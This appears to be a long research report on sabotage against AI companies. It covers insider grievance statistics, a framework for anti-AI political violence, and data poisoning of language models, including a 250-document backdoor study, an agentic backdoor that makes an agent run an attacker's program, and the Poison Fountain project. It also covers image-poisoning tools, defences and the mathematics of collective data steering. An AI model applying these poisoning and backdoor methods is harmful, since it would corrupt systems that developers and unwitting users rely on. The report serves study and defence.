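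*Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005) cites figures showing that revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases and that the insider had a documented grievance in 85%. SC Magazine reports that 62% of the attacks were planned in advance. Most of the attackers had already left the organisation.

Schneier was unimpressed, pointing out that a study of destructive acts would naturally find revenge to be the main motive. Keeney and colleagues had deliberately left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information. They had also found their cases through news reports, court records and Secret Service files, which miss sabotage that victims never noticed or kept quiet about. They acknowledged that this limited how far their findings generalise.

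### Why these cases can't give the odds

Even a perfect collection of saboteurs would leave an employer's main question unanswered. The CERT figures give the probability that a saboteur had a grievance. An employer wants to know the probability that a person with a grievance will commit sabotage, and that can be a completely different number. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(sabotage | grievance) = P(grievance | sabotage) × P(sabotage) ÷ P(grievance)

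Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 2,000 have a serious grievance and one commits sabotage in a typical year. If 85% of saboteurs have a grievance, the chance that a given aggrieved employee commits sabotage in a year is 0.85 divided by 2,000, or about 1 in 2,350. A manager who treated all 2,000 as suspects would be wrong about nearly all of them.

In this example, an aggrieved employee is still about 23 times as likely to attack as a contented one, but that ratio depends on how many ordinary employees are aggrieved. If 85% of all staff had a grievance, the same CERT figure would mean that grievance made no difference. The study had no comparison group of employees who stayed peaceful, so we can't tell which situation applies. Its finding that 80% of the attackers had behaved unusually beforehand has the same problem, because plenty of people behave unusually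 at work, especially when they are unhappy.

The answer also depends on how much harm counts as sabotage. Business Psychology describes a study of a Chinese call centre in which each employee deliberately sabotaged a customer about once every two days. Minor sabotage may be routine among annoyed staff, while deleting a company's production software is extremely rare. The factory studies are closer to what an employer needs, because they started with workers who had a complaint and then measured the damage. But they measured it only for whole plants, so they don't show whether a few people did most of it or many people each did a little.

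### Veilleux-Lepage's framework for AI

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's article in CTC Sentinel is the most developed attempt to apply ideas about grievance to AI. He focuses on political violence, which is narrower and more serious than sabotage, and sorts the grievances into three domains. The first is the economic order, which covers lost jobs, wealth concentrated in a few firms, and the power and water that data centers take from surrounding areas. The second is state and institutional power, which includes surveillance, automated targeting in war, and governments that seem unable or unwilling to restrain AI. The third is social and personal life, where AI may weaken communities or injure someone directly. He expects these grievances to compound one another.

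He thinks AI has introduced an *accountability gap*, meaning harm that no identifiable person decided on. The Nottingham knitters knew whom to blame, but suppose an algorithm rejects someone's claim for benefits. Its designers made their choices months earlier and had never heard of the claimant, and the official at the counter didn't make the decision either.

It isn't obvious that this makes attacks more likely. Veilleux-Lepage himself notes that, according to research on political violence, people act on discontent more readily when they have someone specific to blame. He argues that blame then shifts to whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor who approved a data center, or the building itself. He could well be right, but the idea is hard to test because an attack on almost any target connected with AI would seem to confirm it. Ambrose and colleagues found that saboteurs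 usually strike at the source of the injustice, but that is little evidence of what people do when they can't identify the source.

He also argues that regulators, courts, unions and retraining schemes take years or decades to adapt, while AI systems spread in months, which he calls the "tempo problem". People harmed in the meantime may conclude, often correctly, that nobody will deal with their complaint, and a few may turn to violence. The Yorkshire croppers fit this pattern better than the Nottingham knitters.

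The framework is theoretical. Veilleux-Lepage built it from historical comparisons and early news reports, mostly from North America and Western Europe. He says that he has not tested it on a representative dataset and that it doesn't predict how often violence will occur. He offers it as a set of categories for others to investigate.

### Is grievance necessary?

Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the worries and frustrations he describes, but that when he wrote in April 2026, fewer than a handful had allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He explains this by arguing that grievance is necessary but not sufficient for violence. It provides the "ground floor", and other processes of radicalisation then act on a small number of people. He draws on psychologists who distinguish between coming to hold an extreme opinion and coming to act on it.

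Perceived unfairness is plainly not sufficient for sabotage. The claim that it is necessary is harder to defend, and attackers with other motives are a good test of that claim.

Ideology might motivate an attack without any grievance. In April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then walked to the company's offices and threatened to burn them down. Investigators found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Nothing in Veilleux-Lepage's account of the case suggests that he had lost a job to AI or been personally harmed by it. The framework can still include him, because under it, fear of a future catastrophe is a grievance against institutions that fail to prevent it. Perhaps he did feel that AI companies were wronging him by risking his life. But if every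 strong fear about AI counts as a grievance, then ideological attackers have grievances by definition, and no case could show that grievance is unnecessary for sabotage.

Money and rivalry are clearer exceptions. Someone paid by a competitor to corrupt a dataset needs no grievance against its owner. Charness and Levine (2004), in *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable*, note that some workers steal or sabotage just to enrich themselves, to have something to do or to feel powerful. About one in seven of the CERT cases had no documented grievance, even though the researchers had excluded insiders who were mainly after money. Some motives are also mixed. The ByteDance intern's alleged unhappiness over resources could reflect a sense of injustice or ordinary competition with colleagues for scarce chips.

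So sabotage in general doesn't require grievance. These cases don't refute Veilleux-Lepage, whose claim is about political violence that grows out of AI's effects on society, but within that narrower category the claim is nearly true by definition. It is more useful to treat grievance as a risk factor, like the pay cut in Greenberg's factories, and then ask what else has to be present.

### Conditions that make an attack more likely

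The evidence supports five conditions, though not equally well.

A sense of being wronged is the best-supported cause of sabotage. Theft rose when pay was cut and fell again when pay was restored, and the quality of tires and machines changed with the course of labor disputes. The response depends on how people see their treatment. During the pay cut, workers who had heard a careful explanation rated their pay about as fair as before, even though they had lost as much money as the others.

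An aggrieved person also needs somebody to blame. The saboteurs in Ambrose and colleagues' study and the customer service staff mostly targeted whoever they held responsible, and bystanders seem to find that more acceptable. In Charness and Levine's study, people judging various acts of retaliation at work were more tolerant when the response matched the offence. We don't yet know whether an AI system that hides its decision-makers protects them or just redirects the anger.

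The evidence that a working complaint channel helps is suggestive but weaker. In the fast-food survey, staff who thought procedures were fair saw less theft. According to GRF CPAs (2018), an accounting firm, the CERT researchers advised employers to set up formal grievance procedures. But the CERT study included no employers who had avoided sabotage, so it couldn't show that such procedures work. Caterpillar's workers could complain to the federal workplace safety agency, and their complaints more than tripled in 1992 and nearly doubled again the next year, while the quality of the machines was falling. Safety inspectors, however, can't settle a pay dispute, and a channel probably helps only if the people running it can fix the underlying problem.

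Access determines what an angry person can do. FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005) reports that almost all the CERT attackers had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. Only 43% still had authorised access when they attacked, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005). One developer, laid off just before Christmas, got back in three weeks later with a former colleague's password.

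Approval from peers seems to affect the form of the damage as well as its likelihood. Charness and Levine's respondents found withholding help more acceptable than actively doing harm, and damage to property least acceptable. Union members were a little more tolerant than average, and managers were less tolerant. A group of aggrieved workers may therefore agree easily on careless work but find it very hard to agree on wrecking a server. Somebody acting alone doesn't need anyone's agreement, and the administrator who deleted his employer's software had reportedly been abusive to his coworkers.

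## Can people outside a company poison its models through public data?

In experiments, outsiders can plant a narrow, hidden fault in a model by getting a few hundred documents into its training data. Many protesters want to make models worse in general, but that is much harder, and there is no good evidence that they have done it to a commercial model.

### From a web page to a training set

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that adds a new batch roughly every month. Their software extracts each page's main text, discards pages in the wrong language, applies rough quality rules and deletes near-duplicates. These steps remove most pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw pages through copies of three public filtering systems, and between 0.2% and 15.3% got through.

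Someone without a website can still post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters. The chance of success on a randomly chosen page is therefore

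0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Getting 250 documents into the data would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for automated software but not for one angry person at a keyboard. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, so moderators and spam filters might lower the odds further.

Image datasets are often lists of links and captions, and the developer downloads the pictures later. Whoever controls a web address when the developer downloads from it decides what the developer gets. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets by spending about $60 on expired addresses.

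People who poison data may aim to plant a *backdoor*, corrupt a single concept, or make the model worse at everything. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Corrupting a concept changes what the model associates with it, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat.

Security researchers have mostly studied backdoors. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists normal performance on ordinary inputs as one measure of a successful attack, because it keeps the attack hidden. A protester who wants the whole model to fail would consider an attack unsuccessful if the model still performed normally.

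### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) describes the best-known experiment, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for larger models, as is standard. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

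With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share of its data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents determined success and the percentage hardly mattered, perhaps because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

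The result is narrow. Producing gibberish when triggered is about the simplest backdoor, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so a crawler couldn't miss them and a filter couldn't remove them. They didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and the effect of further training. They poisoned the web text used to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models further, on clean data only, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program.

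When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on 10.5%. Smaller models were less vulnerable.

So a harmful backdoor can survive later training. But 0.1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used. The attack occasionally worked at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in their 250-document study. A reliable backdoor of this kind probably takes far more than 250 documents.

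### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Website owners can direct crawlers to it. Futurism covered its launch in January 2026, following a report in the technology news site The Register. An unnamed insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, they are using a method that people outside those companies could also use.

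The project's website cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so "what's left is weapons". These people fear for humanity and don't report being mistreated themselves. Their motive, like that of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, counts as a grievance only if the definition includes being put at risk by what AI companies do.

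SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project draws on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough to compromise a model. The study showing that 250 documents can do this doesn't support the inference that a steady supply of bad code would ruin a model.

Its poisoned documents all put gibberish after the same phrase. Poison Fountain generates a new page for every request, with different mistakes each time and no common trigger, so the model has no single association to learn. A successful backdoor also leaves the model's general performance intact. Before later training, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

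For general quality, the poisoned share of the data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the proportional increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The experiments gave fractional values of a, whereas standard smooth models of training would normally give 2, meaning that halving ε would cut Δ to a quarter. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens when much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, because training that is more sensitive to rare examples is also more sensitive to poison.

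Suppose that poisoning 1% of the data raised perplexity by 5%. The 0.00016% share in the 250-document study would then raise perplexity by 0.0008% if a were 1, or by about 0.06% if a were 0.5. Neither increase would be noticeable. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did because they were looking for an overall decline. Protesters who wanted to cause such a decline would have to produce a noticeable fraction of everything the developer collects.

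Poison Fountain fell far short of that in the available records. Zhang and colleagues found 14 of its pages in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, all from the developer's own site and none from the one independent site they checked. They also examined 322 samples of its output by hand and found faults such as broken logic or invented facts in 68%, so about a third of the samples were harmless.

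The count of 14 is a minimum, since AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect. The collected material might also survive filtering. Poison Fountain's code passed a public filter for programming data 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code. Its prose passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the filter. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of it, so as of November 2026 there was no evidence of an effect on a model. The movement was also small, with the developer writing more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit forum.

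### Artists' tools

Artists were altering training data before Poison Fountain existed. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Both change a picture in ways people can barely see. Glaze disguises an artist's style, so that a model trained on the picture learns to imitate a different style. Nightshade makes a picture of one thing look like another to the model, which can spoil the model's pictures of that thing for everyone who uses it.

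"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" reports that fewer than 100 images altered with the Nightshade tool could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, produces for a prompt. This is possible because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures of most subjects. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

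Other researchers soon weakened these tools. The protection fades when developers adapt their training methods, and sometimes when they enlarge the images with ordinary software. In 2025 a team from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which learns from examples what the alterations look like and then removes them. It recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. The team described it as a warning to artists relying on the existing tools.

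Artists are also at a disadvantage because they have to choose an alteration before posting a picture and can't change copies that others have already saved. A developer can wait for a better tool for removing the alteration and train on those copies years later.

Filters that remove poisoned data can also remove many clean examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a newer filter for datasets of captioned images that caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average but wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones. At those rates, if a dataset of a billion images contained 100,000 poisoned ones, the filter would remove 98,400 of them along with about 54 million clean images. The 1,600 it missed might have no effect if they were spread over many subjects, but could matter if they all concerned one. The method also failed against some attackers who adapted to it.

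Altering images is still the most popular way to act against AI's use of public data, at least on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In communities devoted to arguing about AI, more than half of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mainly through tools like Glaze. Only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning. Most of these people therefore seem to want to protect their own work, although Zhang and colleagues count Nightshade as a protective tool, which blurs the distinction between protection and poisoning.

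People who discussed such actions were less likely to write toxic posts than others who mainly posted in the same forum and posted about as often. A company would probably be wrong to look for saboteurs among its rudest critics.

### Stack Overflow's answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In May 2024 it announced a deal to supply its content to OpenAI. Some contributors objected that the company was selling their unpaid work to the maker of a product that might replace them. They deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts, in at least one case for seven days.

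Defacing your own answer is sabotage, even when the new text openly explains why, whereas deleting it is withholding. A programmer looking for help loses the answer either way. The protest could hardly have affected a model, because Stack Overflow had published copies of its content for years, crawlers had visited the site many times, and the contributors had agreed to a licence they couldn't revoke.

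People who own a website can refuse more easily, by blocking AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so by July 2025. Contributors to someone else's site can't block crawlers, which may be part of the reason some of them vandalised their own work.

### False pages that a chatbot looks up

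Several widely reported cases of "poisoned" AI probably did not involve training. A chatbot or search engine that looks up a false page while composing an answer may give a false answer, even though the model itself has not changed.

In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search feature gave an answer claiming that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* links this to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. The answer cited a fake news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result. A live search is a much better explanation than training, because the answer cited its sources and there was very little time to collect data, train a model and release it. The hoax gave June 7 as the date of Trump's death, and the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI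 Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) is dated June 25. However, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes the model as having absorbed the story, and the OECD's entry also calls it data poisoning.

The same is true of a hoax that Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours, far too soon for any of them to have been retrained on it.

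Protesters can poison a model's answers faster and more easily through live lookup than through training data. They need only one page that the search feature finds and accepts as a source, rather than hundreds of documents or a place in next year's dataset. A researcher named Triedman told 404 Media that these systems in effect rely on the volunteers who moderate sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia to do the checking.

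The effect is also easier to undo, because the company can block the page or correct the answer the same day. Some products resist false pages better than others. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives more often than the AI summaries at the top of search results did. Among the summaries, Google's debunked most of the false narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

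Reddit took no action against r/poisonai and told AdNews that the group was "clearly satire". A person who read that Vance was 205 years old and had bitten the president would probably recognize it as satire.

### How well the defences work

Filters are the main defence for training data, but most check a document's form rather than its truth. That is why so much of Poison Fountain's code got through them. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean ones.

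Checking the data for mistakes with a language model isn't yet a full solution. Zhang and colleagues asked six models to identify faults in Poison Fountain's output, using the same instructions as human checkers. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

Poisoned examples can be hard to find even in a small dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 good ones from an existing maths dataset to imitate data collected from the public. Most of the filtering methods found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed more than half.

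Deduplication works against people who post the same thing many times. Common Crawl saved 179 pages from one blogger's trap, which fed crawlers nonsense from a small stock of pages, but only 55 were distinct. Deduplication did almost nothing against Poison Fountain or Nepenthes, another trap for crawlers, because both generate new text for each page. At least one Nepenthes page got into FineWeb, a public training dataset. Zhang and colleagues found it while searching portions that contained more than 443 million documents. Finding one page among that many shows that such pages can get in, but not that they do any damage.

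Checking where data came from (its provenance) can catch what filters miss. Reddit users had publicly revealed all three sites that fed this material to Common Crawl, so a developer could have blocked those sites. Protesters often advertise because they want others to join in. A lone saboteur who tells nobody would be much harder to find this way.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

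Later training on clean data has weakened the effects of poisoning in some experiments but not others. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and a researcher told Fortune reporter Nolan (2025) that there was preliminary evidence for this as a defence. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing. After later training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and some of the larger ones less than 15%. But Hu and colleagues found that their folder-name backdoor was as strong at the end of later training as after the first stage of that training. Perhaps training on ordinary conversations gradually corrects a general bias but does not affect a behaviour that needs a special trigger, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

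A developer can also avoid the open web, for example by paying publishers for text. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes a firm that offers AI labs printed books from before 2022. The firm markets them as free of AI-generated text, but they are also too old to contain anything planted to sabotage today's models. However, a model can't learn about recent events or new software from them, and nobody seems to have measured how much safer such data is. Licensed data can still contain sabotage, since OpenAI could have received the defaced Stack Overflow answers under its deal if moderators hadn't restored the originals.

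### Who else gets hurt

The companies that protesters are angriest with are probably the best protected, because they can afford private filters, licensed text and staff to investigate odd results. Universities and small developers often rely on public datasets such as FineWeb and on the public filters that let Poison Fountain's code through. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a similar weakness at hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A few bad documents make up a larger share of a small dataset, so they are more likely to cause general damage there.

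Poisoned public data can also harm people who never chose to use AI. A programmer may copy faulty code from a public repository into working software. A false news page can mislead its readers as well as cause chatbots that look it up to give false answers. Nightshade barely changes how a picture looks to people, but it can still spoil results for users of an image generator who had no part in copying the artist's work.

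## How many people must coordinate to steer a learning system?

Fewer than 1% of a learning system's users can steer it if they all add the same rare pattern to their data and can also change the labels the system learns from. A group needs many more people if it can't change labels or if it wants to change how the system treats something common. Almost all the evidence for this comes from theory and simulations.

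### Withholding, corrupting or giving to a rival

Vincent and colleagues use the term *data leverage* for the power people have over a company that depends on their data. Besides data strikes and data poisoning, they describe a third way to use it, "conscious data contribution", which means giving the data to a competitor. In 2015, for instance, many unhappy Reddit users moved to smaller rivals such as Voat.

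A small group usually achieves little by withholding data. Models improve quickly with their first data and more slowly after that, so a small loss hardly affects a company with a huge dataset. Giving the same data to a small rival could noticeably improve its model, though the rival may still lack the money to compete. A data strike also does the most harm to the strikers, because a recommender system with less data about them gives them worse recommendations. If people delete old data, the company may keep a model already trained on it. Regulators can sometimes make the company delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete both its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

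Poisoning can have a large effect even when few people take part. But if the company finds and removes the poisoned data, it loses only that data, and the attack amounts to a small data strike.

### The mathematics of a planted signal

In *algorithmic collective action*, many people coordinate changes to their own data to steer a learning system. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows how large a group must be for this to succeed.

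Imagine a platform that trains a classifier to label freelancers' résumés by skill. A fraction α of the freelancers form a group. Each member adds the same pattern to her résumé, such as an unusual character every 20 words, and changes its label to one that the group has chosen, such as "software developer". The platform trains on a mixture of edited and ordinary data:

P = α × P\* + (1 − α) × P₀

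Here P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data, P\* is the distribution of the group's edited data, and P is what the platform sees.

The pattern is called the *signal*. The group succeeds if the trained classifier gives the chosen label to résumés that carry the signal, whoever wrote them. S(α) is the probability that this happens when someone adds the signal to a random résumé. The signal's *uniqueness*, ξ, is the share of ordinary data that already contains it, so a smaller ξ means a more unusual signal. The *critical mass* is the smallest group that can reach a given level of success.

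If the platform learns as well as possible from its data, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × Δ

The last symbol, Δ, is the largest difference, among résumés that carry the signal, between the probability of a résumé's most likely label in ordinary data and the probability of the group's chosen label. In the worst case, Δ is 1, meaning some résumés with the signal always have a label other than the group's chosen one. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the worst-case formula, which omits Δ.

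Suppose a platform has a million users, the signal appears in 0.1% of ordinary data and the gap is 1. If 1% of users join the group, 10,000 members use the signal and only about 990 other people have it by chance. The group's success rate is at least

1 − (0.99 ÷ 0.01) × 0.001 × 1 = 0.901

or 90.1%. If only 0.1% of users join, there are 1,000 members and 999 other people with the signal, and the guarantee almost disappears:

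1 − (0.999 ÷ 0.001) × 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The smaller group might still succeed, because the formula gives only a minimum success rate. The group could also choose a rarer signal. If the signal appeared in 0.001% of ordinary data, the same 0.1% of users would be guaranteed a success rate of at least 99%. If it never appeared there, the formula would guarantee success to a group of any size. This fits the earlier finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, although a real model needs a certain number of examples to learn anything.

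Changing how a system treats something common is much harder. If 5% of ordinary data already had the feature, guaranteeing a 90% success rate would take a third of all users. Aggrieved people are more likely to face this harder case, because they usually care about something real, such as a product's rating or how a system treats people like them. They have no reason to care how it treats an odd character unless they can use that character to get something else.

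Members of a collective can sometimes profit by taking part. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider a platform that promotes whatever its classifier selects. If promotion earns a seller an extra $50 and the collective's signal secures promotion 90.1% of the time, each member can expect to gain about $45, as long as the signal doesn't put customers off.

The guarantee is weaker when the platform learns imperfectly. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in August 2024, but the calculations above assume an optimal learner, so the correction doesn't affect them.

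### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelance platform, 25,000 of which they used for training. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with up to ten IT skills. No freelancers took part, so the researchers themselves added a rare dash-like character every 20 words to a random selection of the résumés.

When they changed both the text and the label, they could control the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they had to add the character to about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the model reliably included the chosen skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

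The text-only result probably better reflects what ordinary users could do, since platforms often get their labels from someone else, such as a client or a moderator. Longer training also made the model easier to steer, so a company can't assume that a better-trained model is safer.

### What happens when groups guess, collide or make mistakes

A real group wouldn't know ξ or Δ, because it can't see everyone else's data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, showed how members could pool their data to estimate their power before acting. They simulated a platform with a million car evaluations and a group that wanted certain SUVs rated "Poor". From its own data, the group could be confident of a significant effect only if it included about 10% of users, although just under 5% was enough in the simulation.

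That is still nearly 50,000 people, compared with fewer than 125 résumés in the earlier experiment, presumably because the group had to overcome the many honest ratings these SUVs already had, most often "Excellent". Gauthier and colleagues suggest that large platforms may be more vulnerable, since the same percentage of users is more people and gives better estimates. But organizers would have to recruit those people. The simulation also assumed that members resemble other users, whereas people who campaign against SUVs probably have little data about SUVs to contribute.

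Several groups may also act on the same system without knowing about each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In one case, each group succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone, but only about 25% of the time when both acted at once, even though they had chosen different characters and different target labels. This was probably because the software that splits text into pieces for the model treated the two characters as identical. When two groups used different characters but wanted the same label, they didn't noticeably interfere with each other.

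*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how the groups' sizes and the similarity of their goals affect the outcome. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), lets each group calculate its own minimum success rate, even if it knows nothing about the others. The calculated minimum is lower when the group knows less about them.

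Members of a single group can also undermine one another by misunderstanding the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, simulated members who used the wrong character and a random label. In a group of 0.5% of users, enough of these mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than the larger group with 40% making them. With 20,000 training résumés, about 45 members of the smaller group followed the instructions, compared with about 60 in the larger group. The larger group apparently did worse because its other 40 members were teaching the model something else. Mistakes did much less harm when members got the label right and only the character wrong.

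A company can make steering harder without trying to detect the group. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against models trained with differential privacy, which protects people's privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result, partly through added random noise. Because each member has less influence, a group needs more members to have the same effect. A privacy measure that users might welcome therefore also reduces their influence as a group.

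### Why most groups never form

People who would benefit from a joint effort often leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of music and celebrity fans who try to influence recommendation systems, calls the result "collective inaction". Olson thought groups need organisers and incentives to overcome it.

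Hardt and colleagues apply his idea to data. Suppose taking part costs each member c, and people who stay out still get a share γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c ÷ (1 − γ)

where complete success is worth 1. If taking part costs a tenth of that and outsiders get half the benefit, joining pays once the group's success rate passes 20%. After that the group can grow by itself, so an organiser such as a union might only have to pay the first members. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, joining never pays. This could easily happen with a planted signal, because anyone who learns what it is can add it to his own résumé after the model has been trained.

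The problem is even worse for people who only want to hurt a company. Those who hate the company enjoy its troubles equally whether or not they took part, so γ is 1 and a purely self-interested person would never join. Those who do join must get something from the act itself, such as revenge or the approval of friends. This may be one reason grievances are much more common than organised sabotage.

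Members also have to trust one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that small groups of similar people cooperate more easily, especially if they can punish members who break the rules. Strangers on a forum can rarely check what others submitted. Karan and colleagues mention that infiltrators could deliberately submit the wrong data, and a company that joined the forum would also learn the signal.

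Secrecy is difficult for a large group, especially because a signal works best when it hardly ever appears in ordinary data, which also makes it easy to search for. Anyone who looked would notice a character that suddenly turned up every 20 words in a hundred résumés. The basic theory assumes that nobody looks and that the company trains on whatever it receives.

### The #DeclineNow campaign

Drivers for the American food delivery app DoorDash have tried to coordinate on a large scale. The company pays them per delivery, and they cover their own fuel and maintenance. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites an estimate that drivers lost money on nearly a third of orders after basic expenses. In 2019 two drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, began urging others to refuse any order that paid less than $7. They had noticed that when a driver refused an order, the app seemed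 to offer it to someone else for perhaps 25 cents more.

Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reported that the campaign's Facebook group had more than 26,000 members. *Gaming the Gig Economy*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article of April 2021, reported that the online forum had 40,000 members. Members said they had raised pay across the country, including in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, but Businessweek found "no reliable way to quantify its impact".

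Any gains were probably local. In Sigg and colleagues' model, the app offers each order to available drivers at random and raises the pay after every refusal. If an order starts at $3 and rises by 25 cents each time, 16 drivers in a row have to refuse it before it reaches $7. If 90% of available drivers are in the campaign, this happens about 19% of the time, and the average order pays about $1.83 above its starting price. If half of them are in the campaign, an order almost never reaches $7, and the average gain is about 25 cents.

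DoorDash reported more than 6 million drivers in 2022, so 40,000 campaigners would have been less than 1% of them. That might be enough to plant a rare signal in a model that learns from its data. It would have very little effect on a fixed pricing rule, because the next driver can accept an order that a campaigner declines. In one town, though, a few dozen drivers could be most of those available on a given evening. Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton business school told Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay* that the tactic can work, particularly in very small areas. She also said that drivers have no break room or shop floor where they can share information.

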